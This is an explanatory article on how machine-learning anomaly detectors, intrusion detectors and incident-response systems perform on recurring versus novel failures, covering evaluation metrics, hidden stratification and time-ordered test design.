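# How learned anomaly-detection and incident-response systems perform on recurring and novel failures

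## What do these systems detect, and when is a case novel?

Operators of large software services continuously collect measurements, and many use machine learning to search them for signs of trouble. An anomaly detector flags departures from a system's normal behaviour. An intrusion detector looks for attacks, usually in network traffic. After an alarm, incident-response systems suggest what went wrong, which team should handle the case and sometimes how to repair the fault. All of these systems learn from past records, so their performance depends largely on how closely a new case resembles earlier ones.

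A failure, attack or incident is a recurring case if its type was present in the data that the system learned from or can look up, and a novel case otherwise. The recurring–novel gap is the system's performance on recurring cases minus its performance on novel cases, at the same alarm threshold. These definitions depend heavily on what counts as a "type", which researchers have defined in several conflicting ways.

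### One outage, from telemetry to repair

On 18 November 2025, many websites began returning error pages because of a fault at Cloudflare, which routes and filters traffic for other companies' sites. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation from the post-mortem by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive. After a change to its permissions, a database wrote multiple entries into a file that Cloudflare's Bot Management software reads. The file doubled in size and spread to every machine in the network. It then exceeded the size limit of the routing software on those machines, which caused the software to crash.

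Engineers have to infer such a chain from telemetry, the data that a running system gives off, which comes in three main forms. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as an error rate or the memory in use. The most informative metric that day was the number of HTTP 500 responses, which indicate a failure on the server's side. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025) dates the first failures to about 11:30 UTC. Logs are lines of text that programs write as events happen. In this case, a line recorded that a worker thread had "panicked", meaning it had stopped on an error it could not handle. A trace follows one request through all the services that process it. Traces would have helped here, because the requests failed at one particular step, when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate them. But *ThinkFL* (2025), a paper on locating faults in systems built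 from many small services, points out that such symptoms are indirect evidence and rarely reveal the root cause.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of an incident into detection, triage (judging its severity and choosing a team), diagnosis and mitigation. Cloudflare's engineers first went wrong at diagnosis, suspecting a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic from many machines at once. Computer Weekly reports that they suspected an attack because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence, and because the network seemed to recover briefly early in the outage. They then found the real cause, stopped the file from spreading and replaced it with an earlier version. According to Cloudflare, core traffic was largely back by 14:30, and all systems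 were working normally as of 17:06.

A learned model could have acted at each of these stages. A detector could have raised the alarm based on the error rate, and a classifier could have proposed a type of failure and a team to handle it. A retrieval system could have searched the archive for outages with similar symptoms and suggested the repair that ended them. But a model that interprets new cases by comparing them with old ones can also mistake an unfamiliar failure for a familiar one, as the engineers did in their first guess.

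### What the models learn from

Some detectors are trained only on telemetry from healthy periods. They score each new stretch of telemetry by how badly it fits the trained model and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because they need no examples of failure, they could well have caught the jump in Cloudflare's errors without any record of an oversized file. However, they cannot identify the cause of an anomaly or distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless ones.

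Classifiers learn from failures that people have labelled. A classifier outputs one of the labels in its training data, which makes it more useful for diagnosis. If a failure fits none of these labels, the classifier still returns the nearest one, unless its designers have added open-set detection, which lets it return "none of the known types".

A more recent design gives a language model access to past incidents. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, describe RCACopilot, which they built for Transport, a Microsoft email service that delivers around 150 billion messages a day. In one incident a monitor reported failed connections to a server. Nothing in the alert pointed to the real trouble: the server had run out of UDP ports, the numbered channels it needed to look up the addresses of other machines. RCACopilot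 worked through such a case in steps:

1. It matched the alert to a handler, a workflow that engineers had written for that type of alert, and the handler collected logs, error traces and socket counts. They showed that two out of two test connections had failed, and that one process held 14,923 of the 15,276 UDP sockets in use.
2. A language model condensed this material to between 120 and 140 words.
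3. The system retrieved the five most similar past incidents, each from a different root-cause category.
4. The language model chose the past incident most likely to share the cause and explained its choice. The first option on its list was always "Unseen incident".

Similarity in the third step depends on age as well as content. For two incidents *a* and *b*, with *d* the distance between numerical representations of their descriptions and *T* their dates, the formula is

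similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + *d*) × e^(−α|*T*(*a*) − *T*(*b*)|),

and Chen and colleagues found that α = 0.3 worked best. If the dates are in days, a precedent 20 days old keeps only e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of the weight it would have had on the same day. A fault can therefore sit in the archive, recurring by any definition, and still lose its place in the prompt to less similar but fresher incidents.

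*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does not use handlers. It searches an archive for incidents with a similar title and summary, places up to 20 of them in the prompt with their causes, and has the model write the new incident's cause in free text. Tran and colleagues tested the same method with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, using five past incidents and public reports from five cloud systems. Unlike RCACopilot, which starts from telemetry, this approach starts from what engineers wrote about an incident.

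### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 five-minute windows, of which 100 contain a failure. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real failures that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures: 80 of 278, or about 29%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal windows that the detector wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. An operator who fixes this rate in effect fixes the number of false alarms that staff must look at. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

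F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.42. For diagnosis researchers count correct and incorrect labels in place of alarms, and it is in this sense that Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.766 for RCACopilot over all test incidents.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal window. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table records alarms at only one threshold, so it cannot be used to calculate AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

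Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If there were 10 failures instead of 100, with the same 9,900 normal windows, the detector would catch 8 and still raise 198 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 4%, while recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a model is poor, and precision figures from two services with different failure rates are of little use for judging which detector is better.

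### A new failure, a new normal or a new mix

A detector's performance figures can worsen after deployment for largely unrelated reasons. One is that a new type of failure appears. One of the Microsoft incidents was an attack through remote PowerShell, a tool for administering computers, that crashed processes across a group of servers. The engineers had never seen anything like it and had no troubleshooting guide for it. A new type of failure may lower recall and diagnostic accuracy first.

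Healthy behaviour can also change, which is called a normality shift. If a software update makes a mail server open twice as many connections as before, a detector that learned the old level may raise alarms all day although nothing has failed, which increases its false-positive rate. A single update can both change normal behaviour and introduce a bug, and the false alarms can then make the real one hard to notice.

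Finally, the mix of known failure types can change. Suppose the 100 failures in the table were 75 full disks, of which the detector caught 72, and 25 memory leaks, of which it caught 8. If the proportions were reversed, the detector would, at the same rates, catch 24 of 25 full disks and 24 of 75 leaks. Overall recall would drop from 80% to 48%, with no new failure type and no change in the model. Such swings are realistic, since Chen and colleagues mention a network problem that recurred 22 times within a week in a service that averaged fewer than 13 incidents a week over the year.

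### Rules for calling a case novel

The most common-sense rule is that a case is novel if no earlier case has the same root-cause label. Whether a case counts as novel then depends on how fine the labels are. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted production incidents into four categories, for failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations. Once each category has occurred, no later incident can be novel under that scheme, however unusual it is. The result also depends on how the labels are worded. For one incident unlike any in its records, RCACopilot generated the new label "I/O Bottleneck", while the engineers later settled on "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues consider the two close in substance, but a program that compares labels would count them as different causes.

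A failure can also count as novel because of the component it occurs in. If a payment service runs out of memory, but the training data contain memory exhaustion only in the search service, the case is recurring by cause but novel by component. Both classifications are defensible. An engineer who knows the remedy will call it an old problem, but a detector that has learned the behaviour of the search service may not recognise the failure in the payment service.

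In log monitoring, a case could also be defined as novel if it produces a type of log event, or a sequence of events, that is new to the system. This rule would miss many real incidents. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) examined about 520 incidents and found an abnormal type of event in only 21% of them. Familiar events appeared with abnormal values in 68% and at an abnormal frequency in 67%. Only two incidents had events in an abnormal order, and in both, a procedure for replacing a password or key had deleted the old one before the new one was available.

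Retrieval systems can naturally use a similarity rule, under which a case is novel if no past incident resembles it closely enough. Nobody has to assign labels, but the rule measures only the resemblance between descriptions. At Microsoft, incidents with the same type of alert had similar symptoms but could have different causes, so the rule may treat an incident with a new cause as a recurrence. It can also treat a recurring fault as novel when engineers describe it in different words.

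Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December 2025, 17 days after its November outage, and the second failure is a test case for these rules. It lasted about 25 minutes, and Cloudflare traced it to configuration changes it was making to protect against a vulnerability in React Server Components, a web technology. The second outage is a recurrence if both are classed as "faulty internal change", but it is novel if the first is classed as "oversized feature file". The remedy can be familiar even when the cause is new. A Gmail outage of April 2022 in Tran and colleagues' collection began with a configuration change that disrupted traffic handling, and Google's engineers ended it within 1 hour and 5 minutes by undoing the change. Cloudflare's engineers also went back to an earlier version, though what they restored and why were different.

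An evaluation therefore has to state its rule before its figures for novel cases mean anything.

### How often incidents recur

Chen and colleagues studied one year of incidents in the Transport service. Experienced engineers had assigned each one a root-cause category by hand. Of the 653 incidents, 163 (24.96%) had a new category. Among recurrences, 93.80% came within 20 days. Incidents may recur this soon because the first response left the cause in place, or because the service relied on another that kept failing. Zhang and colleagues add that a permanent fix can take weeks or months to reach every customer.

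Their own figures look quite different. They drew on 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand services of a large cloud provider, between January 2021 and September 2022, and scored how closely current incidents matched archived ones. The best match scored above 0.8 for 18.8% of current incidents, and the researchers call these matches highly relevant. Another 10.7% had no match that reached 0.2, and the researchers call these incidents entirely unique. The remaining 70% or so were neither clear repeats nor clearly new.

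The novelty rates of 25% in the email service and 10.7% in the other study are not directly comparable, because the studies measured novelty differently. Chen and colleagues compared causes, which engineers know only after an investigation, while Zhang and colleagues compared the text of titles and summaries. An incident with a new cause and an ordinary description is novel in the first count but may score well above 0.2 in the second. It is also easier to find some resemblance among nearly 100,000 past incidents than among a few hundred. Finally, the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 are choices, and different cut-offs would change the shares.

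*Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) used a third rule. It measured how many words each of about 2,000 incidents at Salesforce, a business-software company, shared with its closest match in symptom, cause and resolution taken together. Around 6% overlapped by at least half, and 4% were almost identical repeats. The share of recurring incidents is therefore roughly 75%, 19% or 6%, depending on the study. Differences between the companies may explain part of that spread, but the different rules for counting recurrence could produce a large spread on their own.

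Saha and Hoi also found that repeated and non-repeated incidents were similar in severity and in the time engineers took to resolve them, which is evidence against the assumption that novel incidents are always worse. Chen and colleagues write that new root causes are harder to analyse, and two of their examples had the highest severity in their table, but they do not compare the two groups. The Salesforce evidence is also limited. It covers only incidents in the three most serious classes, so it cannot show whether novel faults are more likely to become serious, and by the half-overlap measure the repeated group would contain only about 120 incidents.

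Saha and Hoi attribute the similar resolution times largely to the lack of any system for reusing findings from past investigations, which meant engineers worked through a repeated incident much as if it were new. The similar times may therefore not mean that novel incidents are easy. If Saha and Hoi are right, a good retrieval system would shorten the repeated incidents but not the novel ones, creating a difference between the groups that Salesforce did not find.

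## How can a high overall score hide failure on novel cases?

Overall recall weights every real failure equally, whether or not its type was in the training data. Recurring failures usually outnumber novel ones, so they largely determine the score. A detector can miss most novel failures and still have recall above 90%.

### Recall as a weighted average

Let *q* be the novel share of real failures, *R*_rec the recall on recurring cases and *R*_nov the recall on novel cases. Of *N* failures, (1 − *q*)*N* are recurring, and the detector catches a share *R*_rec of them. It catches a share *R*_nov of the other *qN*. Adding the two catches and dividing by *N* gives the overall recall:

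*R* = (1 − *q*) × *R*_rec + *q* × *R*_nov.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 failures are novel. The numbers are invented.

| | Failures | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Novel | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

If the detector also raises 100 false alarms, its precision is 941 of 1,041, or 90.4%. Recall and precision both look respectable, but missing every novel failure would lower them only to 93.1% and 90.3%. When 5% of failures are novel, catching all of them instead of none raises overall recall by only five points.

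If 250 of the 1,000 failures were novel, the same detector would catch 735 recurring failures and 50 novel ones. Its overall recall would be 78.5%, even though its recall on each group had not changed.

The overall score can also make the wrong detector look better. Suppose a second detector catches 95% of recurring failures and 60% of novel ones. If 5% of failures are novel, it scores 93.3%, slightly below the first detector. If 25% are novel, it scores 86.3% and the first scores 78.5%. The two score the same when about 7% of failures are novel. Both of the novelty rates that researchers measured at large cloud services, 10.7% and 25%, are higher than that. A test set with few novel cases could therefore lead an operator to choose the detector that would do worse in service.

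Overall AUROC is likewise a weighted average of the AUROCs for recurring and novel failures, provided that the evaluator compares both groups with the same normal events. Like recall, it can therefore hide weak performance on novel cases. A system with a high AUROC can also miss many failures at the threshold in use.

### What an overall score rules out

Someone reading a published evaluation may know *R* and *q* but neither of the group recalls. The least favourable possibility for novel cases is that the detector caught every recurring failure. Setting *R*_rec to 1 and solving for *R*_nov gives a lower bound:

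*R*_nov ≥ max(0, (*R* − (1 − *q*)) / *q*).

With *q* = 0.05 and *R* = 0.94, the fraction is negative and the bound is zero. Out of 1,000 failures, the 940 detected could all be among the 950 recurring ones. The detector could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 50 novel failures, and the overall score doesn't show how many. With *q* = 0.25 and *R* = 0.90, at most 750 of the 900 detected failures can be recurring, so the detector must have caught at least 150 of the 250 novel ones, or 60%.

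The bound is above zero only when the overall miss rate, 1 − *R*, is smaller than the novel share. At a novel share of 10.7%, an overall recall of 90% guarantees only about 6.5% recall on novel cases. Someone who also knows *R*_rec can calculate *R*_nov exactly, but any error in *R* is multiplied by 1/*q*. In the first example, rounding 94.1% to 94% would change the calculated *R*_nov from 20% to 18%.

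Political scientists have the same problem when they know how a district voted but not how each group within it voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) calls the weighted average an "accounting identity". It uses limits that Duncan and Davis published in 1953, which have the same form as the bound above. *R* and *q* also limit the difference in recall between recurring and novel cases. For *q* = 0.25 and *R* = 0.90, recall on recurring cases could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 40 points higher than on novel cases. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) describes such limits as "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without further information.

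Jiang and colleagues narrowed the range of possible values by assuming that each group's voting behaviour changes linearly with the make-up of the precinct. In the datasets that fitted their selection rules, the range shrank by about 45% on average and still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. An analyst who knows a detector's recall and the share of failures that were novel in each of many months could try something similar. But the result would depend on an assumption about how recall varies with that share, and if the assumption is wrong, the range can exclude the true value. It is safer to label each failure as recurring or novel and count how many of each the detector caught.

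### Why precision does not split the same way

Every real failure has a type, so an evaluator can calculate recall separately for recurring and novel cases. Precision also depends on false alarms, which belong to neither group because they come from normal events, which have no failure type.

Any method of assigning the false alarms to the two groups is therefore arbitrary. If an evaluator counts all 100 in the example against each group, precision is 90.3% on recurring cases and 9.1% on novel ones. If the evaluator divides them in proportion to the failures, 95 to 5, precision on novel cases is 67%. The first method would make the comparison unfair even if the detector were equally good at both. If it caught 49 of the 50 novel failures, its recall would match its recall on recurring ones, but its precision on novel cases would still be only 33% because there are so few of them.

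The earlier drop in precision when failures became rarer follows from a general formula. With π as the base rate, the share of all events that are failures or attacks, and FPR as the false-positive rate, *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) gives it as:

precision = *R* × π / (*R* × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The paper presents a hybrid detector for denial-of-service attacks on networks that control industrial equipment. On one public dataset, the detector missed 17 of 21,547 attack windows and raised false alarms on 259 of 42,623 benign ones, for a precision of 98.8%. But about a third of those windows were attacks, whereas real traffic on such networks is almost always benign. If one window in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 14% at the same error rates. At the 340 decisions per second that the researchers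 assume, the detector would raise about two false alerts every second.

To keep precision the same, the false-positive rate must fall roughly in proportion to the base rate. In a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. When only 0.1% are attacks, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach 47.4%.

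A change in the base rate can easily hide poor performance on novel cases. In the example of 1,000 failures, precision fell by only 0.1 points when the system stopped detecting novel cases entirely.

### Micro and macro averages

A diagnosis system chooses among many causes, so its evaluators have to combine the results for each cause into one score. A micro average is calculated from the total correct and incorrect answers across all causes. For recall, this weights each cause by its share of the cases, as in the formula for *R*. A macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each cause, so every cause has the same weight.

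Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with 100 cases and three classes:

| | Cases | Correct | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 50 | 45 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Class B | 30 | 25 | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Class C | 20 | 10 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Micro average | 100 | 80 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Macro average | | | 74.4% | 75.7% |

When each case has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The system fails on half of class C, but C makes up only a fifth of the cases, so micro-F1 is still 80%. Macro-F1 weights the three classes equally, so C counts for a third of that score.

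Micro-F1 and macro-F1 can differ considerably. On Microsoft incidents, RCACopilot had a micro-F1 of 0.766 but a macro-F1 of only 0.533. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a micro-F1 of 0.8916 and a macro-F1 of 0.8425. On a dataset of dry beans, macro-F1 was slightly higher than micro-F1, so classifiers aren't always worse on small classes.

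Researchers also use the name macro-F1 for two different calculations. Some average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table. Others average precision and recall across the classes and then compute F1 from those averages, which would give 77.2% in the same example. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a macro-F1 is hard to interpret unless its formula is stated.

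A low macro-F1 beside a high micro-F1 is good evidence that a classifier is weak on rare types, but rare and novel are different properties. A type with three cases in the test set may have had 300 in training, and a type that was absent from training may recur many times in the test period. Macro-F1 also averages known and novel types together. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9 on each of eight known causes and 0 on each of two novel ones, whose labels it cannot output. Its macro-F1 is 0.72, the same as that of a classifier that scores 0.72 on each of ten known causes.

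### Hidden stratification in medical images

Macro averaging only works on labelled classes. In medical imaging, a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They looked for it by using finer labels that a radiologist had added to test images, having a radiologist review a model's mistakes for patterns, and grouping images with a clustering algorithm. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

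One of the models, which detected hip fractures on X-rays, had a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 98.1% over 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 fractures classed as subtle. By these figures, cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but accounted for about 7 of the 12 fractures the model missed. Even if it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would have been about 93%.

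The review of mistakes uncovered a more dangerous weakness in a chest X-ray model. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients already receiving treatment. The untreated cases are the life-threatening ones. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The researchers could split precision this way because a radiologist had labelled every test image for drains, and an image without a collapsed lung can still show a drain. Precision can't be split the same way between recurring and novel failures, because a normal window of telemetry has no failure type.

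All of these subsets could occur in the training data, so they count as recurring cases here. The study is strong evidence that averages can conceal weak groups, but it didn't measure the gap between recurring and novel cases. An experiment in the 2020 conference version, which has the same title, comes closer. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to sort everyday images into 20 broad classes after removing 75% of the dolphin pictures from its training data, which made dolphins rare but not novel. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4 points, from 69% to 65%, while accuracy on dolphins fell by 14, from 78% to 64%.

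A high overall score does not always hide a weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study on the website of the medical-AI developer Harrison.ai, found that a detector of collapsed lungs was statistically no worse in any tested subgroup than overall. The study counted a difference of more than 0.05 in AUROC as clinically significant, and its result covers only the subgroups its researchers chose. In mammography, however, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found a higher risk of missed abnormalities where breast tissue was distorted, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

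### Finding weak groups without labels

Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* that evaluators can test a subset only if their records identify it. Automatic grouping might help where such records are missing, but early results were mixed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' clustering worked well on the chest X-rays. In the high-error group, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method hardly separated the relevant subsets.

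In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate method. A general-purpose image model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a statistical model used these and the classifier's predictions to sort the pictures into 15 groups. Forming the groups required no diagnoses or patient data, but measuring accuracy within them still required correct diagnoses.

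The researchers first added two artificial marks, each correlated with disease, to chest X-rays and treated one as known and the other as hidden. Grouping images by the known mark missed the larger performance differences that the hidden mark caused, while the automatic groups captured them. On real chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, although accuracy in most groups was around 90%. Grouping by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal such low performance.

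Real data come with no list of true hidden groups to check these results against. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that automatically discovered groups may be clinically opaque, in which case staff would know that the model performs poorly on a group but be unable to describe the group or act on it. Bissoto and colleagues also measured accuracy, which counts missed cases and false alarms together. Their most striking group, from a set of skin-lesion images, had an accuracy of only 5%. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so at most 17 of its roughly 700 errors could have been missed cancers. The group therefore shows a serious false-alarm problem but gives very little evidence about recall.

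The method could still hide an entirely new type of failure. Bissoto and colleagues fitted the 15 groups on one set of images and then assigned the test images to them. An operator who did the same with incidents would put the new failure in one of the existing groups, where familiar cases could greatly outnumber it.

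## How should performance on recurring and novel cases be measured separately?

To measure recall separately for recurring and novel cases, an evaluator has to know what the system had already learned or stored when each case arrived. Much of the work therefore comes before the test. A workable protocol has six steps:

1. Fix the rule for when two failures count as the same type before training anything.
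2. Remove duplicates, so that no test case is a copy of a training case.
3. Split the data by time, so that all training cases precede all test cases.
4. Label each test case as recurring or novel according to what the system had available at that moment.
5. Set the alarm threshold on normal data from before the test period.
6. Report recall for both groups at the same false-positive rate, with separate values for each failure type and each training run.

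### The novelty rule and duplicate cases

An evaluator who decides which failures count as novel after seeing the results can make the gap between recurring and novel performance look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector missed 15 failures caused by expired certificates, a type it had never seen. If the evaluator classified them as "authentication problems", a broader type the detector had seen, all 15 misses would move into the recurring group. If that group is large, they may barely change its miss rate.

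This would be a form of data snooping, which Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* as using information that would not be available in practice. Examples include using test data to choose features or settings, ignoring the order of events, and cleaning the data with statistics from the whole dataset. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of them. That count is now old, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

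The rule for separating recurring from novel failures also has to suit the system. A detector trained only on healthy telemetry has no examples of failure to learn from, so every failure is novel to it. An evaluator can compare its recall across failure types, but not between recurring and novel failures.

Duplicates can be common. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset with five days of network traffic. Each record describes a flow, meaning one exchange between two machines. Zaro removed 384,774 of the 2,099,971 usable flows because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as a flow with a different label. In a study of system logs, *LLM meets ML*, Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed from the test set every sequence of log events that also occurred in the training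 set.

Filtering out exact repeats removes real recurring cases, probably the easiest ones. This may lower recall on the recurring group and make the gap between recurring and novel cases look smaller than operators would experience. Removing repeated normal events also changes what a false-positive rate of 1% means, since staff have to deal with a false alarm every time it occurs. It is better to leave exact repeats out of the main comparison and report them in a separate row.

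### What the system had available

A failure counts as recurring only if the system has been updated with an earlier case of the same type. Suppose certificates expire on 3 March, 10 March and 5 April, and engineers retrain the model on 1 April. The first two failures are novel. The third is recurring if the engineers included at least one of the first two in the training data. For a retrieval system, the 10 March failure could count as recurring if the 3 March incident was already in its archive.

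Most recurrences at the Microsoft email service came within 20 days, so a model that engineers retrain once a month could easily receive the second case of a new type before it has been trained on the first. An evaluator who labels a case as recurring only because its type has occurred before would then mislabel some cases that are new to the model. Evaluators should record the date each case entered the training data or the archive, since engineers may not settle on its cause until some time after the incident.

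A failure type can also become novel again when its examples drop out of the training data. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compares retraining on the full history with retraining on a sliding window, which discards old samples. With a 90-day window, a failure that last occurred in January is absent from the training data in June.

*On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared updated models with one that was never updated, using operations data from Google, Alibaba and the storage company Backblaze. (AIOps is the use of AI for IT operations.) The updated models performed better and more consistently. They may have learned new failure types or adjusted to changes in normal behaviour. Listing the failure types in each version's training data would help to separate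 these effects.

### Thresholds, false alarms and training runs

Recall means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Zaro set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign flows, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. Those flows came from the training data, because choosing the threshold on test data would use knowledge that an operator lacks. For one of their detectors, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues instead removed the known anomalies from the training data and used the highest remaining score as the threshold. This gives no false alarms on the training data, but a single unusual normal reading can make the threshold very high.

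Neither method guarantees the same false-positive rate on later traffic. When Zaro set thresholds on earlier traffic and tested three of the detectors on later traffic, their false-positive rates were 1.4% to 1.6%. An evaluator should therefore report both the target rate and the rate in the test period. A single threshold is enough to compare recurring and novel cases from the same period, because both groups share the same normal events. If two detectors have different false-positive rates, the evaluator should also compare them at equal rates. The evaluator can calculate this comparison after the test, but should not present it as the performance an operator would have got.

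Results can also vary between training runs with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and often which samples it learns from. In one of Zaro's tests, a detector caught 88.2% of the flows from an unseen botnet (a network of hijacked computers) with one seed and 0.0% with each of four others, so the average of about 18% doesn't describe any of the five runs.

### What each kind of split measures

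| Test design | What it isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Performance on data very similar to the training data | Learning with near-copies of test cases and knowledge of later events |
| Time-ordered split | Performance on later data | New failure types, normality shift and a changed mix of known types |
| Leave-one-type-out test | The effect of withholding one type | Novelty with the similarity of the remaining types and the loss of training cases |
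| Test on another system | Transfer to a new environment | New types with different equipment, workloads, measurements and labels |

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, measured how much randomly splitting the data overstates the performance of models for IT operations. They used two public datasets. The first covers 29 days on a Google cluster of about 12,000 machines and contains 627,000 jobs after cleaning. The models used a job's settings and its first five minutes of activity to predict whether it would fail. The second contains daily readings from Backblaze's hard drives in 2015, which yielded more than 7 million samples. The models used one week of readings to predict whether a drive would develop an error the following week.

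With 70% of the data used for training and 30% for testing, the average AUROC for Google fell from 0.98 under a random split to 0.94 under a time-ordered split. For Backblaze, it fell from 0.99 to 0.91.

To test whether a random or a time-ordered split gives a better estimate of future performance, the researchers held out the second half of each dataset as the future. They trained and validated models on the first half, repeating each setting 100 times. In one comparison on the Backblaze data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.986 in validation under a random split but 0.923 on the later half, an overestimate of 0.063. Under a time-ordered split, it had 0.934 in validation and 0.927 on the later half, an overestimate of 0.007.

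For a random forest on the Google data, the study's shares of correct and incorrect predictions imply that recall was about 74% under a random split and 55% under a time-ordered one. The false-positive rates also differed slightly, at about 0.85% and 0.71%, so the two recall figures are not exactly comparable. The study is good evidence that random splits exaggerate performance, but it cannot show how much of the drop came from novel failures, because the models predicted only whether a job would fail and did not distinguish types of failure.

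*Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) reports that log anomaly detectors also mostly scored lower under a time-ordered split. Malware research is more relevant to novelty, because malicious programs form families of related variants. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested two detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and uses each part once for testing, Drebin, a linear classifier, had an F1 of 0.85, and DeepDrebin, a neural network, had 0.84. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 to 2018, their F1 fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

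Cross-validation probably puts at least one example of every malware family in the training data, so most of its test cases are recurring. New families could appear in the time-ordered test, but the models in that test were also trained on one year of apps instead of five, and were up to four years old when tested on the last cases. The fall in F1 therefore combines the effects of new families, less varied training data and model age.

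For a fair test, Kan and colleagues also require normal and malicious apps to come from the same period, because otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware.

Even a time-ordered result can depend heavily on the date of the split. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of code programmers will remove, and measures them by concordance, the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they kept lines from the same commit (one batch of changes) together, and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Across five cut-off dates, the forward result ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. For incidents, this suggests keeping all records of one event on the same side of the split and repeating the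 test with several dates. In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, for example, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) divided their three datasets into 28 daily, 36 monthly and 8 weekly periods, trained on the first half of the periods, and tested on the others in order.

A leave-one-type-out test keeps the environment constant. For each of six attack families, Zaro retrained the detectors on benign traffic and the other five families, then measured how many flows of the withheld family they caught. Withholding whole families is stricter than withholding individual attacks, since a detector may recognise a withheld flooding attack by its resemblance to another in the training data. The result still depends on which families remain in the training data.

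Zaro also ordered the flows by time within each family, so every family appeared in both training and test data. The three detectors tested this way caught 96.2% to 99.8% of known attacks, compared with at least 99.9% under a random split. This design shows the effect of time without new attack types, but the dataset covers only five days, which leaves little time for ageing.

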